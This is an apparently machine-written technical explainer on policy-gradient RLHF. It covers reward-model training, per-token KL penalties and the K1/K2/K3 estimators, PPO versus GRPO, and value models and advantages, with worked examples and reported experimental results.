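# Reward models, value models and advantage estimation in policy-gradient RLHF

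## Writing a response as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its output. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training on existing text makes the model good at continuing documents, but a plausible continuation is often not a helpful answer. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives a finished response a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement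 learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

In the third step, the reward model gives one score per response, but the language model chose each token separately, perhaps hundreds of them, and training has to change the probability of each choice. Classic RLHF handles this with a penalty at each token for departing from an earlier copy of the language model, another network that predicts how an unfinished response will turn out, and a calculation that combines the penalties and predictions with the score. The same method works when the score comes from a rule, such as a check on a mathematical answer, in which case it is called a verifiable reward.

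### One round of training

Four networks take part in a loop. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) splits each pass through the loop into generation, assessment and training.

Generation uses only the policy, which is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The policy receives a batch of prompts and writes a response to each by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities.

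The policy finishes each response before it is assessed. The reward model takes the prompt and the whole response and outputs the score. The reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, computes the probability it would have given each token the policy chose. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities determines the penalty at that token. The value model, which many papers call the critic, predicts at every point in the response the reward still to come if the current policy writes the rest. It makes all these predictions in one pass over the complete response, but each depends only on the tokens before that point.

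In the training stage, the program uses the scores, penalties and predictions to calculate an advantage for each token, a measure of how much better that token was than the policy's average choice at the same point. It uses these advantages to adjust the policy's parameters, and it adjusts the value model so that its predictions are closer to the rewards the batch actually received. The updated policy then writes the next batch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loop to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, in 500 rounds of 512 responses each, or 256,000 responses in all.

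| Network | What it supplies | During reinforcement learning | Needed to run the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The responses | Trained | Yes |
| Reward model | One score for each finished response | Normally frozen | No |
| Reference model | Comparison probabilities for the chosen tokens | Frozen | No |
| Value model | A predicted return from each point in the response | Trained | No |

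The reward model stays frozen during training so that the policy has a fixed target. Besta and colleagues explain that the value model must be updated because it predicts the reward the *current* policy will earn, and the policy keeps changing. For example, a policy might correctly complete a half-written proof one time in five at the start of training and four times in five at the end. The value model's prediction for that half-written proof should therefore rise, even though the text and the reward model are unchanged.

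Only the policy writes text, so a deployed assistant needs only the policy. Developers may have other reasons to keep the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) also describes sampling many summaries from a model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. This method uses no reinforcement learning, but it requires the reward model every time someone wants a summary.

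### Prefixes, tokens and returns

Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent that finds itself in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course on RLHF, translates these terms for language models. The state at step $t$ is the prefix $s_t$: the prompt plus all the tokens written before that step. The action $a_t$ is the choice of the next token. The new state is simply the old prefix with the chosen token on the end:

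$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

The transition from one state to the next is much simpler than in robotics or games. A robot that pushes a door may find it locked, but when a language model picks a token, that token is always appended. So unless the model is also calling tools or talking to someone, all the randomness in a response comes from the policy's sampling. A researcher can therefore also restart the policy from any prefix, sample many completions, and see how they tend to turn out, which few physical environments allow.

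An episode runs from the prompt to the end of the response, normally the point where the policy chooses a special end-of-text token. Each step carries a per-token reward $r_t$. At most steps this is only the penalty relative to the reference model, and at the last step $T$ the program adds the score $R$. The return from step $t$ is the sum of what is still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

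Textbook definitions of the return include a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$ so that distant rewards count for less. For language models $\gamma$ is normally 1, which removes it from the formula. Lambert's reason is that people want to improve the whole completion. With a discount factor of 0.99, the score of a 500-token response would shrink to less than one per cent of its size at the first token, so it would have little effect on how the model learns to begin a long answer.

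Without discounting, though, and ignoring the penalties, every $G_t$ equals $R$, so every token has the same return, however good or bad it was. Suppose a user asks, "A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The policy answers, "To undo a 20% discount, add 20% of the sale price. Twenty per cent of $40 is $8, and $40 plus $8 is $48. The shirt cost $48." The correct price is $50. The mistake is in the first sentence, because undoing the discount means dividing by 0.8. The arithmetic that follows is right. But the low score, given at the final token, applies to the whole response, so a method that used the raw score would make the true statement that twenty per cent of $40 is $8 less likely, along with the mistake. Working out which choices were responsible for the score is the credit assignment problem.

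Some descriptions of RLHF don't divide a response into steps. Ouyang and colleagues call their setting a "bandit environment", the term for a problem with a single decision. The model receives a prompt and produces a response, then gets a reward, and the episode ends. The same paragraph of their paper also adds a penalty at each token and a value function, which both belong to the token-by-token description. The two descriptions are compatible because training should raise the same total reward in both. They differ in whether training tries to divide the credit for that total among the tokens.

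### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, in the direction that raises the average return $J(\theta)$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from this average and derive the update in a few moves. Written out, $J(\theta)$ is a sum over every possible response $y$, each one's probability $p_\theta(y)$ times its return. Nobody can enumerate all possible responses. Sampling some of them estimates the average well enough, but not its gradient, because the gradient of a probability is not a probability and one cannot draw samples from it. An identity from calculus gets round this:

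$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = p_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y).$$

The probability of each response is a weight again, so the gradient becomes an average over responses that the policy can generate. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Appending a chosen token to the text is deterministic, so it adds no further terms. At this stage, the return of the whole response, $G_1$, multiplies every term.

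Two substitutions then reduce the noise without changing the average. The first replaces $G_1$ with $G_t$, since a token cannot affect rewards credited before it. The second subtracts from $G_t$ the return that the policy could expect at that prefix anyway, the value $V(s_t)$. Subtracting it is harmless because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one whatever the parameters are, so an amount that does not depend on which token the policy chose cancels out on average. What remains, averaged over the ways in which the response might continue, is the advantage $A_t$, and the formula is

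$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[A_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1) + \dots + A_T \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_T \mid s_T)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a_t$ after prefix $s_t$. For each token, the formula takes the change in the parameters that would make that token more probable after that prefix and multiplies it by the token's advantage. It then adds up the results over the response and averages over many responses. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

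In the shirt example, suppose that after "To undo a 20% discount," the policy writes "divide" 60% of the time and "add" 40% of the time. Suppose also that "divide" always leads to a score of +1 and "add" to −1, with no penalties. The value of the prefix is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the advantage of "divide" is 0.8 and that of "add" is −1.2. After "add", the expected return stays at −1 through all the correct arithmetic that follows, so those later tokens have an advantage of zero and only "add" has a negative one. This calculation uses the true values, but real training has only the value model's estimates of them.

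Training on the raw return would eventually teach the model the same thing, but using the advantage takes fewer samples. Correct statements about twenty per cent of $40 appear in both good and bad answers, so with the raw return, the undeserved increases and decreases in their probability would cancel over enough samples.

Most classic RLHF applies the formula through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed so that one batch of samples could serve for several updates without the policy running away. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes

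$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right],$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token that started at a probability of 0.10 earns nothing further once it passes 0.12, and a bad one nothing further once it drops below 0.08. If an update has pushed a token the wrong way, the minimum keeps the full correction in force. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with no limit at all.

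The ratio in PPO and the penalty relative to the reference model are easy to confuse because both compare the policy with an older version of itself. The ratio uses the policy that generated the current batch, which PPO replaces every round, and it limits how far the policy moves in each round. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model, which is a copy of the policy from the start of reinforcement learning and never changes.

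### From 2019 to the present

PPO came out of work on robots and video games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, using a reward model trained on people's choices among four continuations. In the style tasks, the policy wrote only 24 tokens per episode, and 5,000 comparisons were enough that people preferred its output to that of the original model 86 per cent of the time. In one variant, the researchers kept collecting labels as the policy changed and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, so that its training data would stay similar to the text it had to score. This helped with summarization but made no clear difference to style.

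Stiennon and colleagues worked mainly on summaries of Reddit posts, shorter than 48 tokens, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The earlier work had used one network for both the policy and the value model. Stiennon and colleagues used two, because updates to the value function could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. They initialized the value network with the reward model's weights. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only on examples.

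InstructGPT is the classic example of this arrangement. Its prompts covered almost anything that customers sent to OpenAI, and its responses could run to about a thousand tokens, so a single score had to cover about forty times as many decisions as in the first style experiments. The appendices to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describe a reward model and a value model, each with 6 billion parameters, which the team used for policies of every size up to 175 billion. People preferred the responses of the smallest policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

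All three studies used a learned reward model and trained a value function, either inside the policy's network or in a separate one. Since 2024, many systems have dropped the value model. Shen and colleagues date this change to the introduction of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt instead of predicting returns, and it spread mainly through training on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Saving memory was a large part of the appeal, because a value model is a second large network to train, with its own gradients and optimizer state. PPO is still in use, and Besta and colleagues name VAPO as a recent reasoning system that keeps the value model. They also say that PPO assigns credit to individual tokens more faithfully than GRPO does, which can be true only where the value model's predictions are reasonably accurate.

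## The reward: a score for the finished response and a penalty on each token

### A score learned from comparisons

The reward model begins as a copy of a language model that can already respond to prompts. Developers add one small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a number. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization system with public code, and trained the reward model by minimizing

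$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x, y_c) - R_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters. The function $\sigma$ converts the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's into the probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a difference of one point gives 73 per cent and a difference of three gives 95. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores three points higher and 3.05 when it scores three points lower.

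The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different amount for each prompt would not change it either. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a 4 for a poem can't be compared with a 2 for a recipe. Between two responses to the same prompt, a lead of one point always corresponds to predicted odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

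The zero point of the reward scale does vary between training runs in practice. Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models with four random seeds. For the models with 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on the validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, which is larger than the typical spread of scores within one model (1.4). Accuracy at predicting people's choices was 66.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

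Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the exact policy gradient, because the return and the value rise equally and the advantage stays the same. The zero point matters when training combines scores with numbers from elsewhere, such as the value model's first predictions. In OpenAI's 2019 code, which Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) goes through line by line, the value function initially predicts zero for every prefix. If scores averaged 5, those predictions would all be wrong by about 5.

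That code therefore normalizes the scores. It samples responses from the pretrained model, measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of their scores, and then uses $(R - \mu)/s$, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on these responses. Dividing by $s$ matters because the penalty for leaving the reference model is in the same units as the score, so halving every score would have the same effect on the objective as doubling the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues instead shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero, as did Huang and colleagues.

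### Why only the last output counts

A language model computes an internal representation at every token, so the added layer can produce a number at each one, but the program keeps only one number. In Huang and colleagues' system, this is the output at the end-of-response token, and the preference loss depends only on that output. The 2019 code did not need an end token because every continuation was 24 tokens long and the program used the output at the last one. The choice of token is a convention, as long as training and scoring use the same one.

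The training data compares only complete summaries, so it doesn't determine what the outputs at earlier tokens should be, and a reward model trained this way does not give token-by-token feedback even though it produces an output at every token. Huang and colleagues found that these earlier outputs were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they examined. One of their examples is a summary that begins "Been with GF for 15" and ends "leave me alone?". The outputs at its first six tokens lie between −4.5 and −7.0. The output is still −1.83 at "alone", then rises to 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token, which is the summary's score. Someone who read these outputs as a running assessment would wrongly conclude that the summary was very bad until its last two tokens.

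The rule causes problems when a response has no end token, usually because the policy reached the maximum length first. The reward model's output at the last token is then one of the untrained numbers. Huang and colleagues replace it with −1, and they suspect, but could not confirm, that Stiennon and colleagues did the same. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar rule, which gave −1 to any continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. The current documentation for Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source library, recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score instead. The result still depends on the untrained number, but it is always lower than the reward model's output.

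A flat −1 has no such guarantee, so the zero point matters here too. For one Reddit post in Huang and colleagues' paper, a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters gave −1.66 to the human-written summary and −3.42 to a summary from the policy before reinforcement learning. A response that ran out of space would have earned more than either. The penalty deters such responses only where ordinary ones score above −1, which happens more often once training has raised the scores.

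Huang and colleagues also describe how the problem can arise by accident. Programs add filler tokens to make every example in a batch the same length, and many reuse the end token as filler. The supervised training step before RLHF then ignores the real end tokens along with the filler, so the policy never learns to stop.

### The reward at each token

The other part of the reward compares the policy with the reference model. For the token $a_t$ that the policy chose after prefix $s_t$, write $p_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for its probability under the policy and $p_t^{\text{ref}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ for its probability under the reference model, and let

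$$\ell_t = \log p_t - \log p_t^{\text{ref}}.$$

This log-ratio is positive if the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives it a lower one. Classic RLHF sets the per-token reward to

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta\,\ell_t & \text{for } t < T,\\[2pt] -\beta\,\ell_T + R & \text{for } t = T, \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The program computes these rewards once, with the policy that wrote the batch, and treats them as fixed numbers while it updates the policy.

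The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the sum of the log-ratios is the log-ratio of the whole response $y$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = R - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t = R - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The average log-ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero if both models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. Training therefore maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

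Huang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which is also the default in Hugging Face's library. With this setting, a response that is $e^{20}$ times as probable under the policy as under the reference model (a log-ratio of 20) incurs a penalty of one point of score. In a 40-token summary, that corresponds to making each token about 1.65 times as probable on average. The penalty discourages divergence from the reference model but doesn't cap it. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with small models, the KL divergence rose to around 50 and 85, giving penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points. The policy's score rose by more than the penalty, although an AI judge preferred its summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time.

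If training could run to its optimum, the result would have a simple form, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all the factors equally and cancels when the probabilities are normalised, so only differences between scores matter here too. At this optimum, the score minus the penalty is the same for every response to a prompt, so the policy can't be improved by favouring one over another. With $\beta = 0.05$, each extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, though training runs stop well short of that.

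The penalty is a small difference between two log-probabilities, so anything that distorts either one also distorts the reward. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, because it changes the probabilities from one calculation to the next. Before computing the log-probabilities, the 2019 code divides the network's raw outputs by the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. When Hugging Face's engineers informally tested leaving out this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

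When each token has its own reward, adding a constant to every reward affects longer responses more, because they receive the constant more times. An optional step in some PPO programs can have a similar effect. It subtracts the batch's average per-token reward, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the average back. For a 40-token response with a score of 4 and no penalties, the average reward per token is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.62, so a reward of zero becomes −0.06, and each additional token lowers the total reward by that amount. When Huang and colleagues tried this step, their policies wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons. They don't attribute the change to this arithmetic, but lowering the total reward for each additional token would favor shorter summaries.

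### When the penalty is a bonus

$\ell_t$ is often negative, even though the KL divergence can't be, and the penalty at that token then adds to the reward. In the shirt problem, at the point where the policy writes "divide" 60 per cent of the time and "add" 40 per cent, suppose the reference model would write "divide" 30 per cent of the time and "add" 70 per cent. The log-ratio is $\log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ for "divide" and $\log(0.4/0.7) = -0.56$ for "add". With $\beta = 0.05$, writing "divide" lowers the reward by 0.035 and writing "add" raises it by 0.028.

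On average the policy still pays, because it samples a token more often when it has raised that token's probability. Here the average cost is $0.6 \times 0.035 - 0.4 \times 0.028$, or about 0.01. The general proof takes one line. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\ell_t] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right] \le \log \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)} = \log 1 = 0.$$

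The bonuses are useful because they raise the reward when the policy samples a token it has made very unlikely, which pushes that token's probability back up towards the reference model's. A penalty that was never negative would lose this half of the signal, as some of the experiments below illustrate.

### Early tokens and later divergence

The return from step $t$ excludes earlier penalties but includes all later ones, because the token chosen at step $t$ changes which prefixes come next.

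An early token can therefore lead to a large penalty even if the policy and the reference model give it the same probability. Suppose that both give the word "Wait" a probability of 5 per cent at the end of a calculation, so its own log-ratio is zero. The trained policy may have learned to follow "Wait" with a long routine of checks that the reference model would hardly ever write. Each token of that routine adds to the penalty, and the return after "Wait" includes the whole penalty. If the checking doesn't raise the score by enough to offset it, training makes "Wait" less probable, as well as the tokens of the routine.

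Some algorithms combine the penalties across tokens. Lambert contrasts PPO, which subtracts a penalty from each token's reward, with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which has no value model and compares each response with the others to the same prompt. RLOO subtracts the response's total penalty from its score and applies the resulting advantage to every token. Each token's advantage therefore includes the penalties on earlier tokens, which add noise but cancel out over many samples, so the average gradient is the same.

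### Putting the penalty in the loss

GRPO leaves the score alone and puts the penalty directly into the function that it maximizes. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which trains on scores from grading rubrics, writes out the standard version. For one response it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A\big) - \beta\,(u_t - 1 - \log u_t)\Big], \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

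The first part is PPO's objective, with one advantage $A$ for the whole response. The expression after $\beta$ estimates the KL divergence from the single token that the policy sampled. It is one of three common estimators, which take their names from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of PPO:

$$K_1 = \ell_t, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell_t^2, \qquad K_3 = u_t - 1 - \log u_t.$$

K1 is the log-ratio that classic RLHF uses. Averaged over the policy's samples, K1 and K3 both equal the KL divergence at that prefix. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, so it better measures how far the policy has moved. K2's average does not equal the KL divergence, but its gradient is useful.

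A good estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of its gradient. Changing the policy's parameters alters the KL divergence in two ways: it changes the estimator's value on a given response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the two effects as two terms, where $K$ is whichever estimator the program uses:

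$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t K_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta K_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t K_t\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

Putting the penalty in the loss gives only the first term, because the software differentiates the penalty's formula but not the sampling. Putting it in the reward gives only the second, because the software treats rewards as constants. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) also notes that, for losses computed on sampled responses, averaging the gradients does not give the gradient of the average loss.

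For K1 the first term is zero, because $\nabla_\theta \ell_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which averages to zero over the policy's choices. The second term is therefore the whole gradient, so putting K1 in the reward gives exactly the right update. Putting K1 in the loss gives no penalty on average, whatever the value of $\beta$, but adds noise.

Using K3 in the loss gives a real penalty, but not the one its value measures. *iGRPO* (2026) derives its gradient as $(1 - u_t)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The 1 averages to zero, as before. In the remaining term, multiplying by $u_t$ makes the average weight each token by its probability under the reference model instead of the policy. The result is the gradient, at each prefix, of the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the policy hardly ever writes what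 the reference model often would. The RLHF objective uses the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is large when the policy often writes what the reference model would not.

When K2 is a term in the loss, its gradient is $\ell_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this gradient averages to the gradient of the reverse KL divergence at that token, even though K2 itself does not average to the divergence.

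| Estimator | Average gradient when in the reward | Average gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reverse KL of the whole response | Zero |
| K2 | Neither KL divergence | Reverse KL at each prefix, without later effects |
| K3 | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Forward KL at each prefix, without later effects |

To see what the bottom row implies, suppose that the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5, training has pushed it down to 0.001, and the policy happens to sample it. Then $u_t$ is 500 and K3 is about 493. With $\beta = 0.05$, K3 in the loss pushes the token's probability up with a weight of about 25. K3 in the reward gives a penalty of about 25, which pushes the probability further down, while K1 in the reward would give a bonus of 0.31. If the policy has instead raised a token from 0.001 to 0.9, K1 in the reward gives a penalty of 0.34, while K3 in the loss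 pushes the probability down with a weight of just under 0.05. That weight can never exceed $\beta$, however far the probability has risen. GRPO's usual penalty therefore responds weakly when the policy has made a token more likely, and strongly when it samples a token it has made much less likely.

Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, because the two forward terms in the table cancel.

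### What happens in training

Shah and colleagues first checked the algebra on a toy model that generates sequences of zeros and ones, whose true gradient they could calculate. Only K1 in the reward matched the true gradient on average, and K3 in the reward had the largest error. They then trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, using RLOO and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

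K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value of $\beta$. K1 in the loss should have behaved like training with no penalty. Some runs did, but others became unstable, and Llama was stable at only one of the four values. K3 in the loss and K1 in the reward both trained smoothly, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen scored on average 6 per cent higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss on mathematics tests, and 19 per cent higher on college science questions not used in training. Llama scored 16 per cent higher on mathematics and 4 per cent higher on science. These are relative improvements, so 6 per cent would take a model from 50 to 53 correct answers in a hundred. Shah and colleagues examined the policies' randomness and their forward divergence from the reference model, and concluded that neither explained the difference.

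The K3 option in Hugging Face's PPO trainer therefore looks risky, because the trainer puts the penalty in the reward, and that is the configuration that collapsed with K3. The trainer uses K1 by default but offers K3 with the comment that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator", which is fair when K3 is used to measure the divergence.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, a 2025 paper on language models that fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right, tested all three estimators in the loss. With K1, the estimated divergence fell far below zero, which a true divergence can't do, and the gradients grew uncontrollably. Training was stable only with K2. The paper also reports that K3's gradient is that of the KL divergence in the other direction, although it uses the names "forward" and "reverse" the opposite way round.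 Shah and colleagues found K3 in the loss stable, so its failure here may be related to this kind of model, for which the penalty applies to the whole sequence.

Whichever estimator is used, putting the penalty in the loss causes another problem, because the penalty then acts on each sampled token as if the rest of the response were fixed. In the earlier example, "Wait" has a log-ratio of zero, so $u_t = 1$ and K3 contributes no gradient at that token, however large the penalties in the routine that follows. Yao and colleagues show that the gradient omits a token's effect on later penalties even when every response comes from the current policy. If the responses come from a slightly older policy, PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$ also multiplies a penalty in the reward, along with the rest of the advantage, but not GRPO's separate penalty.

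Moving GRPO's penalty into the reward, as in classic RLHF, is the obvious remedy, but it can make training collapse. Yao and colleagues tried it on three Qwen3 models, with a verifiable reward for mathematics, and all three runs collapsed. This happened because GRPO calculates advantages by subtracting the average score of the responses to a prompt and then dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose all the responses are correct and each has a score of 1. After the penalty, their scores differ only by $\beta$ times the differences in their log-ratios, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$. Differences meant to be minor become as large as the usual difference between a right and a wrong answer. Shah and colleagues had no such collapse with K1 in the reward, but they used RLOO and, in other runs, a variant of GRPO, neither of which divides by the standard deviation.

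Yao and colleagues instead calculate GRPO's advantage from the original scores, then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end. They measured how often a model solved a problem in at least one of 16 attempts. With a 30-billion-parameter model, their method beat the penalty in the loss on all six mathematics benchmarks, including by 64 per cent to 51 on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American competition for school students. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty in the loss did better on four of the six, twice by a negligible margin and twice by more than five points. Accounting for later divergence is mathematically correct, but its practical benefit is less certain. They also ran their method with K3 in place of K1 on the smallest model, and each estimator did better on three benchmarks. The K3 run did not collapse, so a penalty that is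 never negative apparently does not cause collapse in every algorithm.

### When $\beta$ is zero

Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the penalty, so there is no need to keep a reference model in memory. Lambert observes that penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards verifiable rewards, and that many reasoning projects turn them off.

With a learned reward model, the penalty is the only part of the training loop that keeps the policy near text on which the reward model has some chance of being right. Without it, the policy is freer to exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model learns to predict people's preferences from the kinds of response that were available for comparison, and its predictions are less dependable on other kinds. The summarization data that Huang and colleagues used gives some idea of how much its accuracy can vary. The training comparisons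 covered 47 pairings of policies, and the validation comparisons covered 241. Their smallest reward model was right 77 per cent of the time on one batch of validation data and 51 per cent of the time, close to chance, on another.

A rule that checks a numerical answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. If the policy finds a way of reasoning that the reference model would almost never have produced, and the answers are correct, a penalty only slows it down. Shah and colleagues cite this argument from DAPO, a 2025 system for training reasoning models without any penalty, and much of their own evidence supports it. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave better results in their mathematics runs, and no penalty did best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 also made the results worse on the college science questions, even though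 a stronger penalty might be expected to protect abilities that the training doesn't exercise.

The case for removing the penalty is weaker than those runs suggest. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the 30-billion-parameter model did better with no penalty than with GRPO's usual one on all six benchmarks, but the 4-billion-parameter model did worse on all six, and by 17 points on the 2024 AIME problems. A penalty can also stabilize training, whatever the source of the reward. In large projects, the program that generates responses often lags behind the policy's updates, so training uses text from an out-of-date policy. When Shah and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles in this way, runs without a penalty became unstable. Adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss kept training stable, with $\beta$ at only 0.005.

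The stabilizing penalty can refer to a model other than the original one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a GRPO baseline with a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the current batch, which serves much the same purpose as PPO's clipping. With a sparse reward at the end of each episode, removing this penalty made the error rise during training instead of falling.

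## The value model: what an unfinished response is expected to earn

Once a response is finished, the program can compute its score and the penalty at every token. Judging a single token also requires comparing these results with what would have happened on average, which the value model estimates at every prefix.

### Value, Q and advantage

The value of a prefix is the return that the current policy would earn on average if it wrote the rest of the response from there:

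$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t].$$

Each possible completion counts in proportion to its probability under the policy, so the value depends on the policy as well as on the text. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, also define an action-value function, for which the usual symbol is $Q$. It is the expected return once the policy has chosen a particular next token:

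$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, a_t].$$

The advantage is the difference between the two, $A_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$. Since $V(s_t)$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's choices, the advantages at any prefix average to zero, so if one token is better than average, another must be worse.

For language models, $Q$ has a simple form. The return from step $t$ is $r_t$ plus the return from step $t+1$. Choosing the token settles both $r_t$ and the next prefix. The expected return from step $t+1$ is therefore just the value of that prefix:

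$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}), \qquad A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Lambert notes that in a general environment, the first equation needs an average over possible next states. For a language model, training a separate network for $Q$ is unnecessary because the reward and two neighbouring values are enough to calculate the advantage.

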